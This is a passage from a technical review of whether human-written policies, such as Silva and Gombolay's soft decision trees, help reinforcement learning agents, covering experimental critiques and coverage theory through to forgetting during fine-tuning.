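Even if two agents earn similar rewards, a person may prefer the tree because they can read it. Tambwekar and colleagues tested this in the October 2021 version with 231 participants, who watched short videos of a simulated car and predicted what it would do next. They predicted first without help and then with an explanation of the car's policy, given as a tree, a text, a simplified text or a short program.

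Participants who had the tree predicted the car's actions more accurately overall than those who had either text, yet they rated the simplified text as more useful than the tree. People with little background in computer science made better predictions with the simplified text.

The trees in this study came from the workers' data, so the study shows that people can use such trees but not that they can understand a policy after PPO has changed it. The rewards in the main experiment are those of the soft trees that PPO trained, and the table doesn't include the scores of those trees after conversion into readable rules. The results therefore don't show the trade-off a user would face between high reward and readable rules.

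The October 2021 version also describes a demonstration on a small wheeled robot in the Robotarium, a laboratory that researchers can use remotely. The robot followed a trained Taxi policy and carried its passenger to the airport. The researchers report no scores for robots running the other policies, so the demonstration is a working example of one policy and can't be used to compare them.

### The authors' limitations and later work

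Tambwekar and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed people would rather describe a policy in words than build a tree on a screen. They did not test this. The assumption is important to their method because the workers had already built correct trees before writing anything, and the translator then introduced errors. A user who can manage the drag-and-drop form would avoid those errors by building the tree directly.

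The researchers also limited the trees to four levels to keep the job manageable for the workers. Pilot studies suggested that four levels were enough for most behaviour in Taxi and Highway, but other tasks may need deeper trees. The researchers hoped that a larger set of examples would reduce the translation errors.

The researchers also tried adding BERT, a language model pretrained on a large body of text, to one of the simpler translators. Its accuracy fell from 86.0 to 81.8 per cent in Taxi and from 80.1 to 77.2 per cent in Highway. The researchers thought they had too little data to adapt BERT to such a specialised job, and expected pretraining to help more with a larger dataset.

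Tambwekar and colleagues published the work in *IEEE Robotics and Automation Letters* in June 2023, and no independent team appears to have repeated the experiment. Both tasks are small simulations, so a repeat would take fairly little compute by current standards. It could also include comparisons that the original lacks, such as a better-trained network in Highway and agents that start from the workers' own trees.

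Later research changed the method instead. In a master's thesis on robot learning, Zhu (2026) uses large language models to turn a person's instructions into the structure of a policy, then learns the policy's numerical values from demonstrations. This resembles the earlier project, where words also supplied the policy's form and data adjusted its numbers. But Zhu's policies learn by imitating an expert rather than from a reward, so they can't show whether reinforcement learning would have reached the same level without the instructions.

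## When have policies written by people outperformed agents trained from scratch?

Silva and Gombolay found a much larger benefit from human rules than Tambwekar and colleagues, but only in some of their tasks. The rules made little difference in two simple control tasks. In the full game of StarCraft II, only the agent that started from the rules won any games. One of the two researchers wrote the rules for these experiments. In the wildfire study, agents that started from rules from 15 volunteers also beat the baselines.

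### Rules written by a researcher

Silva and Gombolay chose four tasks of increasing difficulty. The first was cart pole, a balancing task. The second was lunar lander, in which a spacecraft fires its engines to land gently on a pad. The other two come from StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players gather resources, build an army and fight in real time. In the Zerglings task, a small practice scenario, a squad searches a map for enemy creatures and kills them. The fourth task was the full game against the built-in computer opponent.

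The experiment compared the tree initialised with human rules to a randomly initialised tree, an ordinary neural network and an LSTM, which is a network with a memory of earlier steps. Two other agents also drew on the human rules. LOKI spent its first episodes copying the actions the rules recommended, then switched to reinforcement learning. DJINN copied the structure of the human tree but not its rules.

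The table gives the trees' results in the three smaller tasks, in thousands of points.

| Starting tree | Cart pole | Lunar lander | Zerglings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rules, able to grow | 449 ± 15 | 86 ± 33 | 8.9 ± 1.5 |
| Human rules, fixed size | 415 ± 27 | 49 ± 20 | 8.8 ± 1.5 |
| Human rules, 5% negated | 426 ± 30 | 50 ± 22 | 5.1 ± 1.1 |
| Human rules, 10% negated | 369 ± 28 | 45 ± 22 | 5.9 ± 1.2 |
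| Human rules, 15% negated | 424 ± 29 | 45 ± 22 | 4.1 ± 1.1 |
| Random rules | 401 ± 26 | 55 ± 19 | −1.3 ± 0.6 |

An agent can earn at most 500 points in one episode of cart pole, so a score of 449,000 must be a total over many episodes. Agents can raise these totals by learning early as well as by ending with a good policy.

The highest-scoring tree started from human rules and beat the random tree in every task, but it could also grow new branches during training. In Silva's code for an earlier version of the paper, the random tree could not. If the published results came from similar code, the fixed-size human tree is the fairer comparison. It led the random tree by 14 in cart pole and trailed it by 6 in lunar lander, and both differences are well within the uncertainty. The advantage in lunar lander therefore seems to depend on growth. Silva and Gombolay don't report a random tree that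 could grow, so it is unclear whether growth helps only when the tree starts from good rules.

In the Zerglings task, the human tree scored nearly 9 with or without growth, while the random tree ended below zero. The ordinary network and the LSTM also did worse than the human tree, even though Silva and Gombolay had searched for good settings and given both seven layers. LOKI performed about as well as the rules it had copied but did not improve on them.

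### Rules with mistakes in them

Silva and Gombolay tested how good the rules had to be by reversing the sign of randomly chosen numbers in the human-written tree. Reversing a weight can turn "if the cart is right of centre" into "if the cart is left of centre", and reversing a number in a leaf can make the recommended action the least likely one.

In the two simple tasks, these mistakes had no clear effect. The cart-pole tree with 15 per cent of its numbers negated even scored slightly higher than the intact fixed-size tree. In the Zerglings task, the damaged trees lost between a third and a half of the intact tree's score, but even the worst scored far above the random tree.

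However, the percentages may overstate the damage. A newly written tree is mostly zeros, because each question leaves out most of the inputs, and negating a zero changes nothing. Unless the researchers chose only non-zero numbers to negate, a tree with 15 per cent of its numbers negated could have kept most of its rules. This would also help explain why the scores don't fall steadily as the percentage rises.

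### Weak baselines in the simple tasks

Silva and Gombolay write that their baselines appear unstable in cart pole and lunar lander, and suggest that their version of PPO might lack some of the refinements that make PPO work well. They add that the trees succeeded with the same version. Sharing a version makes the comparison between their agents fair, but it doesn't show how the trees would compare with a well-built standard agent.

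Silva's code supports the suspicion. Standard PPO scales each update by the ratio between the new and old probabilities of the action the agent took. The code disables that calculation and instead uses a measure of how much the full set of action probabilities changed. The ordinary network for cart pole is also very small, with four units in each hidden layer.

The same code sets the random seed to 0 before each of the five runs in the simple tasks. A randomly initialised agent would therefore start all five runs with the same network, although the simulated cart or spacecraft would still start in different positions. An unlucky initial network would affect every run, and the ± figures would not reflect this.

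The code accompanied the preprint, *Neural-encoding Human Experts' Domain Knowledge to Warm Start Reinforcement Learning* (2019), and the researchers may have changed it before the final experiments. They also made some effort to tune the agents, since the preprint's appendix describes searches for good settings. Even so, the small differences in cart pole and lunar lander are too fragile to show that human rules beat training from scratch.

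The Zerglings gap is much larger, but it may also be partly due to weak baselines. Panda, Kale and colleagues (2026), who built a new set of StarCraft practice maps, report that simple agents already reach the top of the performance range in the game's existing mini-games, which include the Zerglings task. Silva and Gombolay controlled each unit with a separate agent and used their own list of 37 inputs, so the tasks may not be equally difficult. Still, training from scratch can probably do better than a random tree that finishes below zero on a mini-game.

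### The full game of StarCraft II

The full game gives the agent 193 inputs and 44 actions. The table shows how often the agents won against each level of the built-in opponent.

| Opponent | Human tree before training | Human tree after training | Every other agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very easy | 14% | 100% | 0% |
| Easy | 10.9% | 100% | 0% |
| Medium | 11.3% | 82.2% | 0% |
| Hard | 10.7% | 26% | 0% |

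The other agents never beat even the easiest opponent in 5,000 episodes of training. The human-written tree won about one game in seven at the start, which gave it some victories to learn from, and training made it far better than its original rules.

Silva and Gombolay also used a safeguard in this task. If the agent's chance of winning fell after an update, they restored the earlier version and collected new experience. They present this as a remedy for a general difficulty for reinforcement learning agents, but they don't list the agents that used it. Even if all of them did, it could help only an agent that sometimes won. An agent that loses every game can't get worse by this measure, so its updates would never trigger a restore.

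The three-action limit in Silva's code would also favour the human tree. It applies in both StarCraft tasks but in neither of the simple ones. In a given situation, a randomly initialised agent can try only three arbitrary actions out of 44 until training changes how it ranks them.

The limit greatly helps the human tree by raising the highest possible starting probability of the recommended action from about 0.06 to 0.58, so the agent follows the tree's rules much more closely. This code applies the limit to ordinary networks as well as trees, so if Tambwekar and colleagues reused the code, the limit can't explain the trees' lead over the network in Highway.

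### Why did the imitating agent fail?

LOKI and DJINN both had access to the human rules, and neither won a game. This seems to answer the objection that the baselines were weak. Silva and Gombolay conclude that an agent needs the rules built in from the start.

DJINN's failure fits this conclusion, because it received the tree's structure without its rules. LOKI's failure is harder to interpret, because the rules themselves won no games when run as an ordinary program, so even a perfect copy of them would lose. Surprisingly, the soft version of the rules won 14 per cent of its games, although the exact version won none.

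Silva's code suggests a possible reason. One of the rules that LOKI copies should order more supplies when the player has less than 4 left, but it calculates the remaining supply backwards, subtracting the limit from the supply in use. The result is normally zero or negative, so the test is almost always true. The rules for training workers and soldiers come after this test and would almost never run. A player that followed the program exactly would keep ordering supplies and never build an army.

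If the published experiment contained this mistake, LOKI was learning from a teacher that could not win. The human tree may have contained the same mistake, but a soft tree sometimes takes its second or third choice, and training can correct a faulty rule. This would explain the results in the table, though only the final experimental code could confirm it.

The human tree's improvement from 14 to 100 per cent is still good evidence that rules which sometimes win can make learning possible in a task like this. Panda and colleagues describe the full game's reward as sparse and noisy, so a well-tuned agent that started from scratch might also have failed to win within 5,000 episodes. The improvement is much weaker evidence that building rules into a tree works better than imitating them.

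### Rules written by volunteers

In the wildfire study, the two drones moved on a grid of 500 by 500 squares. Each drone's six inputs gave its distances from the fires and whether it was the closer drone to each one. The reward was the negative of the distance between the drones and the fires, so a perfect score would be 0. The drones could not communicate but used the same policy.

Silva and Gombolay turned each participant's rules into a tree, trained it, and compared the results with their strongest baseline, the randomly initialised tree. Each score is a median, and the interquartile range is the width of the middle half of the results.

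| Agent | First 50 episodes | Interquartile range | Final 50 episodes | Interquartile range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants' rules | −23 | 19 | −7.9 | 29 |
| Random tree | −87 | 26 | −52 | 7.9 |

The participants' policies outscored the random tree by 64 points at the start of training and by about 44 at the end. Both differences were statistically significant (p < 0.001 and p = 0.011). The participants' policies also improved significantly with training, but they were already better in their first 50 episodes than the random tree was at the end.

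According to the abstract, the increase is more than 80 per cent before training and more than 60 per cent after it. The improvements in the medians are about 74 and 85 per cent, so the abstract's figures must come from a different calculation.

Outcomes also varied widely, so a person who writes one set of rules can't count on getting the median result. Because no score can be above 0, an interquartile range of 29 means that at least a quarter of the participants' trained agents scored −29 or worse, which is below the median score of the participants' policies before training.

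The significance tests also have a problem. Silva and Gombolay used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which is for paired measurements, such as one person's score before and after training. It suits their test of whether training improved each participant's policy. But a participant's agent has no natural partner among the runs of a random tree, and Silva and Gombolay don't explain how they matched agents to runs. A different pairing could give a different p-value. The gap at the start is so large that this probably doesn't matter there, but the result after training is less secure.

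### Should a standard agent have learned to follow a fire?

The wildfire task ought to be fairly easy to learn from scratch. A drone gets a better reward as soon as it moves closer to a fire, so it doesn't have to stumble on a long sequence of correct actions to get useful feedback. A good policy is also simple, because the drone only has to choose a fire and keep moving towards it. Given this, the best baseline finishing at −52 is surprising.

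LOKI and DJINN, the two agents that learned from human rules, did even worse. Both used the best participant's rules, yet they finished behind a tree with random rules. An agent that spends its early training copying a good policy should at least start well in such a simple task. According to the preprint's appendix, the researchers reused their baseline networks from lunar lander in the wildfire task. Tuning them might have improved them considerably.

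Another possible explanation for the baseline's poor score is that its training runs got stuck at a similar point. The random trees' final scores had an interquartile range of only 7.9, and erratic training would probably have spread them more widely. For example, both drones might have learned to follow the same fire. A participant could avoid this with a rule based on one of the menu's checks, "If I am the closest drone to Fire 2". In that case, the human rules would have supplied something that the baseline could not easily find through small improvements.

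The study doesn't distinguish between these explanations. It shows that people with no experience of the task, mostly computer science students, could write rules that gave an agent a much better start, but not that a well-tuned standard agent would still have been behind at the end of training.

### Later comparisons

No one appears to have repeated these experiments with stronger baselines. Most newer comparisons test programs that a language model writes and revises, with no reinforcement learning afterwards, so they don't test a written policy as a starting point for training.

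The broadest of these comparisons, by Zhang and colleagues and by Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill, favour the programs in most environments. Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill's programs fell behind on tasks that required setting joint torques. Silva and Gombolay's trees choose from a short list of actions, so they don't have to set torques. People and language models can specify a rule like "go towards the fire" much more easily than the exact force a knee should apply.

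Written behaviour also did better in a StarCraft comparison. In *Cooperative Multi-Agent Planning with Adaptive Skill Synthesis* (2025), language models that can read images control a team of units and write reusable skills as code. The system won 57 per cent of its battles with the Protoss, one of the game's three races, well above the win rates of the leading reinforcement learning methods for teams of agents. The battles involve small groups of units, so the result is closer to the Zerglings task than to the full game. The system also plans and adds skills while it plays, which a fixed set of human rules can't do.

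Other results are closer to a tie. *Synthesizing Reactive Character Behaviors for Continuous Games via Programmatic Policy Search* (2026) describes a system by Weng (2026) in which a coding agent repeatedly revises a rule-based controller, using rewards, logs, tests and replays to decide what to change. Weng reports scores competitive with those of PPO.

Some of the newest work does not compare policies written by people with agents trained from scratch. *EliteTable* (2026) presents a method that improves the source code of policies for standard control tasks, and its evaluation includes ten separate searches in each environment. The researchers write that matched comparisons with neural policies are still needed to establish the strengths of each approach.

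Some studies have found that policies written as programs cope better than neural networks with situations that differ from those in training. *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (2025) re-examined these claims and found that, in some cases, the difference came from the experimental set-up. The programs used only a few inputs, while the networks received many more, and networks that received similarly sparse inputs could also cope with the new situations. It also found that neural policies tend to be more sensitive to the choice of reward because they are better at maximising it.

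The same problem could affect Silva and Gombolay's results. Their best tree for the Zerglings task began with six questions, which would use only a fraction of the 37 inputs, while the ordinary network had to learn which inputs were important. Part of the tree's advantage may therefore have come from people selecting the inputs rather than from their advice about what to do with them. Training a network on only the inputs that appear in the rules would separate the two effects.

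## When does human guidance save exploration?

In Silva and Gombolay's full StarCraft II games, only the agent that started from human rules had any wins to learn from. In a much simpler task, we can calculate how much such a start helps.

In a simple example, an agent moves through a corridor of 20 steps and chooses between a correct and a wrong action at each one. A wrong action sends it into a side passage, where it stays until the episode ends. The agent earns 1 point if all 20 actions are correct and 0 otherwise. *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning* (Uchendu, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) analyses the same kind of task under the name "combination lock".

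An agent that acts at random succeeds with probability (1/2)^20, so it needs 1,048,576 episodes on average for its first success. Until then every episode scores 0, so the scores don't show which actions were correct.

Suppose a person writes a policy that takes the correct action 90 per cent of the time at each step. It succeeds with probability 0.9^20, or about 0.12, so the first success takes about 8 episodes. If the person has misunderstood one step, and the policy takes the correct action there only 5 per cent of the time, the probability falls to 0.9^19 × 0.05 and the first success takes about 148 episodes. If the policy never takes the correct action at that step, it never succeeds, which makes it worse than no guidance, since a random agent would eventually succeed.

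### Feedback at every step

Suppose instead that the agent earns a point for each correct action. If it goes wrong at step 7, it can tell that it stopped scoring there and try the other action next time. If it never repeats a mistake, each wrong guess uses up only one episode. A random agent guesses wrong at about 10 of the 20 steps, so on average it completes the corridor in its 11th episode. The 90 per cent policy is wrong at about 2 steps, so on average it completes the corridor in its third.

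| Starting policy | Episodes to first success, reward only at the end | Episodes to first success, reward at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 1,048,576 | 11 |
| 90% correct | 8 | 3 |
| 90% correct, but 5% at one step | 148 | 4 |
| 90% correct, but 0% at one step | never | 4 |

The human policy's advantage over the random one falls from a factor of about 127,000 to less than 4. Completely misunderstanding one step now adds only about one episode, because the mistake shows up immediately in the reward. PPO would need many more episodes than this because it changes its policy gradually, but it would also benefit from a reward that shows where the policy went wrong.

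### Measuring coverage

Coverage is how often the starting policy reaches the situations and actions that a good policy needs. Xie, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Finetuning*, measure it with the single-policy concentrability coefficient,

C* = max over t, s, a of d_t^opt(s, a) / d_t^ref(s, a).

The numerator is the probability that an optimal policy is in state s and takes action a at step t. The denominator is the same probability for the starting policy, which Xie and colleagues call the reference policy. The coefficient is 1 if the two policies behave identically, and it grows when the reference policy gives little probability to something the optimal policy does.

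In the corridor, the optimal policy takes the correct final action in every episode, while the 90 per cent policy reaches that step and takes the correct action with probability 0.12. The ratio is largest there, so C* is 1/0.12, or about 8. C* is 148 for the policy with one weak step, 1,048,576 for the random policy and infinite for the policy that never takes one of the correct actions. Each value is also the expected number of episodes until the first success. The two quantities are equal because the corridor has only one successful route, and they would differ in most tasks.

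A related but less strict measure is based on states alone. The agent reaches the last step after 19 correct actions, so the state-only coefficient for the 90 per cent policy is 1/0.9^19, or about 7. If that policy always got the last action wrong, its C* would be infinite, but its state-only coefficient would still be about 7 because it would reach the last step just as often.

### Why policy-gradient training depends on coverage

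PPO is a policy-gradient method, which means that it adjusts each parameter according to the slope of the expected score. In the corridor with a reward only at the end, the expected score J is the product of the 20 probabilities of acting correctly. If a parameter θ sets each probability p through the sigmoid function, the slope of the score with respect to that parameter is

dJ/dθ = J(1 − p).

The slope is about 0.0000005 at every step for the random policy and about 0.012 for the 90 per cent policy, which is some 25,000 times steeper. The random agent's problem is therefore more than bad luck in sampling, because the slope would be close to zero even if the agent could calculate it exactly.

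The formula also shows how training corrects a person's mistakes. When the policy takes the correct action at one step only 5 per cent of the time, the slope for that step is 0.0064, nearly ten times the slope for the others, so training corrects the weak step fastest. But if that probability is 0, J and every slope are also 0, so training cannot correct the mistake. A soft decision tree with a softmax has an advantage over exact rules here because it always leaves some probability on the actions the person advised against.

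Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, prove a general version of this dependence. They measure coverage by the distribution mismatch coefficient,

D∞ = max over s of d^opt(s) / μ(s),

where d^opt(s) is roughly the share of its time that an optimal policy spends in state s, and μ(s) is the probability that a training episode starts in that state. For a simple policy-gradient method with exact slopes, the number of updates needed to come within ε of the best score is at most proportional to

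D∞² |S| |A| / ((1 − γ)⁶ ε²).

Here |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Doubling the mismatch quadruples the bound. Agarwal and colleagues also prove that some dependence on the mismatch is unavoidable for methods that use only the slope.

Every episode in the corridor starts at the first step, so μ(s) is 0 at every other step, D∞ is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. If each episode started at a randomly chosen step instead, a random agent would have a one in two chance of success from the last step and a one in four chance from the second-last. Averaged over all the starting steps, it would succeed about once in 20 episodes.

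Mismatch also limits methods that learn from estimates. In 2002, Kakade and Langford proposed conservative policy iteration, which makes a small change to the policy at each round. As Agarwal and colleagues summarise their result, the remaining shortfall after T rounds is at most about

D∞ ε₁ / (1 − γ)² + 1 / ((1 − γ)√T),

where ε₁ is the average error in the agent's estimates over the states it trains on. More training shrinks the second term but not the first. An agent can have accurate estimates on average and still do badly if its errors are in the few places that a good policy would visit, and D∞ measures how much this can matter.

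Natural policy gradient rescales each update. If its slopes are exact, it needs at most 2/((1 − γ)²ε) updates, whatever the mismatch. But a real agent has to estimate its slopes from episodes, and a random agent in the corridor would score 0 in nearly all of them. When Agarwal and colleagues allow for imperfect estimates, the bound can depend on the mismatch again.

### A guide that only has to reach the right places

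A person can rarely place a robot or a game in any state they like, so Uchendu and colleagues use a guide policy to reach the states they want. The guide acts first in each episode, and the learning agent finishes it. Early in training, the guide takes nearly all the steps. Each time their combined performance passes a threshold, the guide stops a little earlier, until the agent handles the whole task alone.

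In the corridor, the 90 per cent policy would act as the guide, taking the first 19 steps and leaving the agent to choose the last action. The guide reaches that point in about 1 in 7 episodes, so the agent can soon try both actions there. The guide then stops after 18 steps, and the agent learns the 19th action, already knowing the 20th. Trying both actions at every step this way would take about 130 episodes.

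Following the human policy until it succeeds by chance takes only 8 episodes, so the gradual method is slower here. But if the human policy always gets the last action wrong, following it never succeeds, while the gradual method works as well as before because the agent chooses that action itself. If the human policy always gets the tenth action wrong, it never reaches the later steps, and the agent gets no help in learning them.

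The theory reflects this difference. Uchendu and colleagues assume that the guide visits the states an optimal policy visits, with a state-only coefficient of at most C, but they make no assumption about how well it acts. They analyse a simplified version of their method with ε-greedy exploration, in which the agent usually takes the action that looks best and sometimes takes a random one. After T episodes, its shortfall is at most proportional to

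C H^(7/3) S^(1/3) A^(1/3) / T^(1/3),

where H is the number of steps, S the number of states and A the number of actions. Without a guide, ε-greedy exploration can need a number of episodes that grows exponentially with H, as in the corridor.

The guide removes the exponential growth only if C stays moderate as the task gets longer. For a person who is right 90 per cent of the time, C is about 7 in a corridor of 20 steps but about 34,000 in one of 100 steps. Longer tasks therefore require more accurate advice at each step, and keeping C at about 7 in the longer corridor would require the person to be right about 98 per cent of the time. Even the 90 per cent policy would need far fewer episodes there than a random agent, which would need about 10^30.

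Uchendu and colleagues' experiments with a simulated robot arm support the idea that a guide's value lies in reaching useful states. They trained one policy to pick up any object, which it did 90 per cent of the time. It picked up a specified object only 5 per cent of the time, by chance, but it still moved the arm to where the objects were. When this policy guided learning on the harder task of picking up the specified object, the results were only slightly worse than with a guide trained on that task, and much better than with the same learning algorithm and no guide.

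The order of the handover seems to matter less. When the guide acted for a random number of steps in each episode, the agent learned more slowly at first but reached a similar final score.

They also varied the number of demonstrations used to train the guide. The table shows the success rate for picking up any object.

| Method | 20 demonstrations | 20,000 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the demonstrations | 19% | 92% |
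| Reinforcement learning with the demonstrations in its memory | 0% | 93% |
| The same algorithm with a guide | 91% | 95% |

With 20,000 demonstrations, the choice of method made almost no difference, and Uchendu and colleagues suggest that exploration was no longer limiting performance. All three methods used the same demonstrations, so the table compares ways of using prior knowledge and can't show how an agent without demonstrations would have done. The results are averages over three seeds.

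A bad guide can also slow learning. Uchendu and colleagues give the example of a maze guide that has learned to stand still. The agent would be stuck near the entrance for most of its training and could learn more slowly than one that explored at random.

### When exploring from scratch is just as good

The figure of 1,048,576 episodes applies to an agent that explores blindly. An optimistic agent treats every untried action as promising until it has tested it. In the corridor, it would learn that a wrong action leads to the side passage, where nothing earns a reward. The corridor and side passage together contain 39 combinations of place and step, each with two actions. An optimistic agent tries at least one new action in every episode, so it must succeed within 78 episodes, without any human advice.

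The human policy's advantage therefore depends heavily on how the baseline explores. The 90 per cent policy needs 8 episodes, compared with a million for blind exploration and at most 78 for optimistic exploration. Standard PPO explores by sampling from its current policy, so in this task it would behave much like the blind agent. Optimistic exploration is harder in realistic tasks because the agent has to estimate how unfamiliar a situation is. Uchendu and colleagues note that this is difficult when the agent uses a neural network to process camera images.

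Xie and colleagues ask how much a reference policy can help if the alternative is the best possible exploration. They compare two strategies. One collects episodes with the reference policy and calculates a good policy from those records alone. For a small enough ε, it needs about

H³ S C* / ε²

episodes to come within ε of the best score, ignoring constants and logarithms. The other strategy disregards the reference policy and explores optimistically from scratch, which takes about H³SA/ε² episodes. The formulas differ only in that one contains C* and the other contains A, the number of actions.

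It would seem natural to do better by combining the two. Xie and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no algorithm can. For C* of at least 2 and ε of at most 1/12, any algorithm that plays fewer than a constant times

H³ S min(C*, A) / ε²

episodes will fall short by at least ε on some task with a reference policy of that quality. The best strategy is then either to rely entirely on the reference policy's data, if C* is smaller than A, or to ignore the policy, if A is smaller.

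The proof uses tasks in which the reference policy chooses at random among a few of the available actions. The best action is always one of those few, so the learner can ignore the rest, but it still has to test each of the few. This saves a lot of testing when the policy narrows 44 actions down to 8, but none when there are only two actions to begin with.

In the corridor, C* is 8 and A is 2, so the bound gives the human policy no advantage over optimistic exploration. This is consistent with the figures of 8 and 78 episodes, because the theorem concerns the hardest tasks of a given size and the corridor is an easy one. A single success reveals the whole route, and the agent doesn't have to repeat actions to average out chance. With 44 actions at each step, as in Silva and Gombolay's StarCraft agent, a 90 per cent policy would still have a C* of 8, so the bound for using its data would be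 about a fifth of the bound for exploring from scratch.

Combining strategies can help when the reference policy is good for only part of the task. If the person knows the first 15 steps of the corridor and the policy acts at random for the last 5, success takes about 155 episodes on average. If the person knows only the first 5 steps, it takes about 55,000. Xie and colleagues' hybrid algorithm follows the reference policy through the part it covers and explores optimistically from there. By their calculation, it can beat both other strategies if the uncovered part is short and coverage of the rest is good.

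### The same information as a reward

The corridor table shows that a more informative reward can provide most of the advantage of a human policy. For one kind of reward, adding this information is provably equivalent to changing the learner's starting point.

In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell studied reward shaping, which means adding extra rewards to encourage progress. Careless shaping can lead an agent to collect the extra rewards and neglect the task. They avoided this by giving each state a potential, Φ(s), and paying the agent for changes in it:

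F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

An agent that returns to where it started gains no extra reward overall, because its losses along the way cancel its gains. Under standard conditions, a policy that is optimal with the extra reward is also optimal without it.

Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, a note from 2003, compares two Q-learning agents. Q-learning keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the future reward from each action in each state, and adjusts it after every step. One agent receives the shaping reward, while the other instead starts with estimates that are higher by Φ(s). Wiewiora proves that if both have the same experiences, their estimates change by the same amount at every step.

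Suppose the potential Φ is the share of the corridor's 20 steps that the agent has completed correctly, Φ is 0 in the side passage, and the discount factor γ is 1. After four correct actions, Φ is 0.20, and a fifth raises it to 0.25.

- The shaped agent starts with estimates of 0. It receives a bonus of 0.25 − 0.20 = 0.05, so its estimate was 0.05 too low.
- The other agent starts with an estimate of 0.20 for this state and 0.25 for the next. It receives no bonus, but it moves to a state that looks better by 0.05, so its estimate was also 0.05 too low.

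If they take the wrong action instead, both find their estimate was 0.20 too high. Either agent can learn the corridor almost as quickly as with a reward at every step, although neither starts out knowing which action is correct. The potential is the same for both actions in a state, so it doesn't change the agent's initial behaviour and only helps the agent recognise progress after it has made some.

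A person can therefore give an agent the same information by changing the reward or by changing the agent's initial estimates. The proof covers only estimates of how promising each state is, like the borderline warm start that Kadkol and Wong tested. It doesn't show that every human-initialised policy has an equivalent reward, because it leaves out policies that initially favour some actions.

The equivalence also requires that the agents choose actions by comparing estimates within a state, which most standard methods do, and that they have identical experiences. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls the conditions unrealistically strict and cites work proving that some kinds of shaping help agents that learn a model of their environment.

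Even perfect potentials may not help if the agent's initial value estimates are poorly matched to them. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examines a 25-by-25 grid in which each square's potential is its true value. This makes the shaped value of an optimal action 0. If the agent's estimates also start at 0, an optimal action looks no better than one it has never tried. Slightly pessimistic initial estimates solve the problem, because an optimal action then looks better than untried ones as soon as the agent tries it.

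### Coverage in language models

When training starts from a language model, the starting policy is the model itself, and an action can be a whole answer. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, define coverage for this case as

C_cov = max over x, y of π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x),

where x is a question, y is an answer, π_ref is the starting model and π* is the best policy. It is roughly the number of answers one would have to draw from the starting model before a good one appeared by chance.

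Foster and colleagues distinguish two quantities that the corridor example combines: the number of answers the model has to generate and the number that have to be scored. Scoring can take a lot of work if a person has to read the answers or a program has to check a proof. They find that an algorithm designed to seek informative answers can learn from a moderate number of scores even with poor coverage, when the starting model almost never gives a good answer. PPO doesn't explore this way, and they call its exploration passive.

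Poor coverage does raise the second cost. In their framework, any algorithm that avoids scoring a large fraction of all possible answers must generate a number of answers that grows with

min(C_cov, exp(R_max / β)),

provided that the answers have enough features. R_max is the range of the rewards, and β sets the strength of a penalty for moving away from the starting model. To prove this, they hide one good answer among many. The algorithm can either search blindly through the possible settings of the model or keep drawing answers until the good one turns up.

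Their algorithm, SpannerSampling, nearly achieves both aims. It generates many answers but obtains scores only when a pair of answers differs in a way that the scored ones don't cover. It needs fewer scores because the reward depends on a limited number of features that many answers share. The corridor has no such features if we treat the 20 actions as a single answer, since a sequence with 19 correct actions scores the same as one with none.

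Foster and colleagues define the best policy as the one with the highest reward after subtracting the penalty β, so a strong penalty rules out policies that rely on answers the starting model rarely gives. Coverage can then look good because this best policy is closer to the starting model. Their theorems also assume a simplified model, similar to a network in which training changes only the last layer.

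Exploring one word at a time can reduce the computation further. Foster and colleagues replace coverage of whole answers with coverage of single steps, under an extra assumption about the form of the best policy. In the corridor, this would lower the coefficient from 1,048,576 to 2 for the random policy, and from 8 to 1.1 for the 90 per cent policy. The human policy's advantage almost disappears when the agent can solve the problem in small pieces, as it does with a reward at every step.

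### A test with ten episodes of advice

Duong and colleagues' warm start relies on the assumption that a language model's first ten episodes cover enough of the states and actions that an optimal policy would visit, even if the model plays badly overall. The experience their agents saved suggests that this assumption is reasonable for their six small tasks.

Training agents on the same number of episodes of random play did not help, and neither did training them on episodes from an ordinary agent at the start of its training. The benefit therefore came from what the language model did, not simply from training before practice. A larger model gave no clear advantage over one with 7 billion parameters, but one with half a billion was not useful.

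The results across tasks partly fit the corridor example. In Mountain Car, a car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, and loses a point at every step until it reaches the top. Several baselines stayed at −200, the score of an agent that never reaches the top. The warm-started agent did better, but didn't find the best policy. In cart pole, the agent earns a point for every step that the pole stays up, so even an untrained agent gets useful feedback. Cart pole was the only task where Duong and colleagues found a setting in which the warm start did worse than ordinary training. They suggest that the task may be too easy for the advice to matter.

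In Frozen Lake, where the agent has to cross a four-by-four grid without falling into a hole, the language model received a record of the rewards at each square it had visited, which the ordinary agent did not. Duong and colleagues say that the model could not solve the task without this record, so part of the saving may come from the record rather than the model's general knowledge.

The theoretical guarantee Duong and colleagues cite also applies to a different procedure. It comes from a 2022 paper by Song and colleagues, whose algorithm mixes earlier data with new experience throughout training. Duong and colleagues found that mixing alone was not enough. Their agent instead trains on the language model's episodes first and then discards them.

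Their experiments measure coverage only through its effect on learning. Random play can cover a small grid quite well but did not help, so the language model's episodes may have helped because they contained more successes. Frozen Lake has only 16 squares and four actions, so it would be easy to count how many of the moves on an optimal route appear in each set of episodes and check whether that number predicts how much less experience the agent needs.

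## Does training keep or erase the human starting behaviour?

Good coverage helps an agent only while it still behaves like its starting policy. Training changes the policy from the first update, and most early experience comes from the beginning of the task. In a neural network, the same parameters control behaviour in many situations, so an update that improves the first few steps can damage a skill the agent needs much later in the task.

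Fine-tuning, the further training of a policy that has already learned something, can erase skills the policy started with. In *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) call this forgetting of pre-trained capabilities. They divide a task into close states, which the agent visits from the start, and far states, which it can reach only through the close ones. While the agent practises in the close states, its skill in the far states decays. It gets no feedback about this loss until it reaches the far states, and by then it may have to learn the skill again.

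### Forgetting with two parameters

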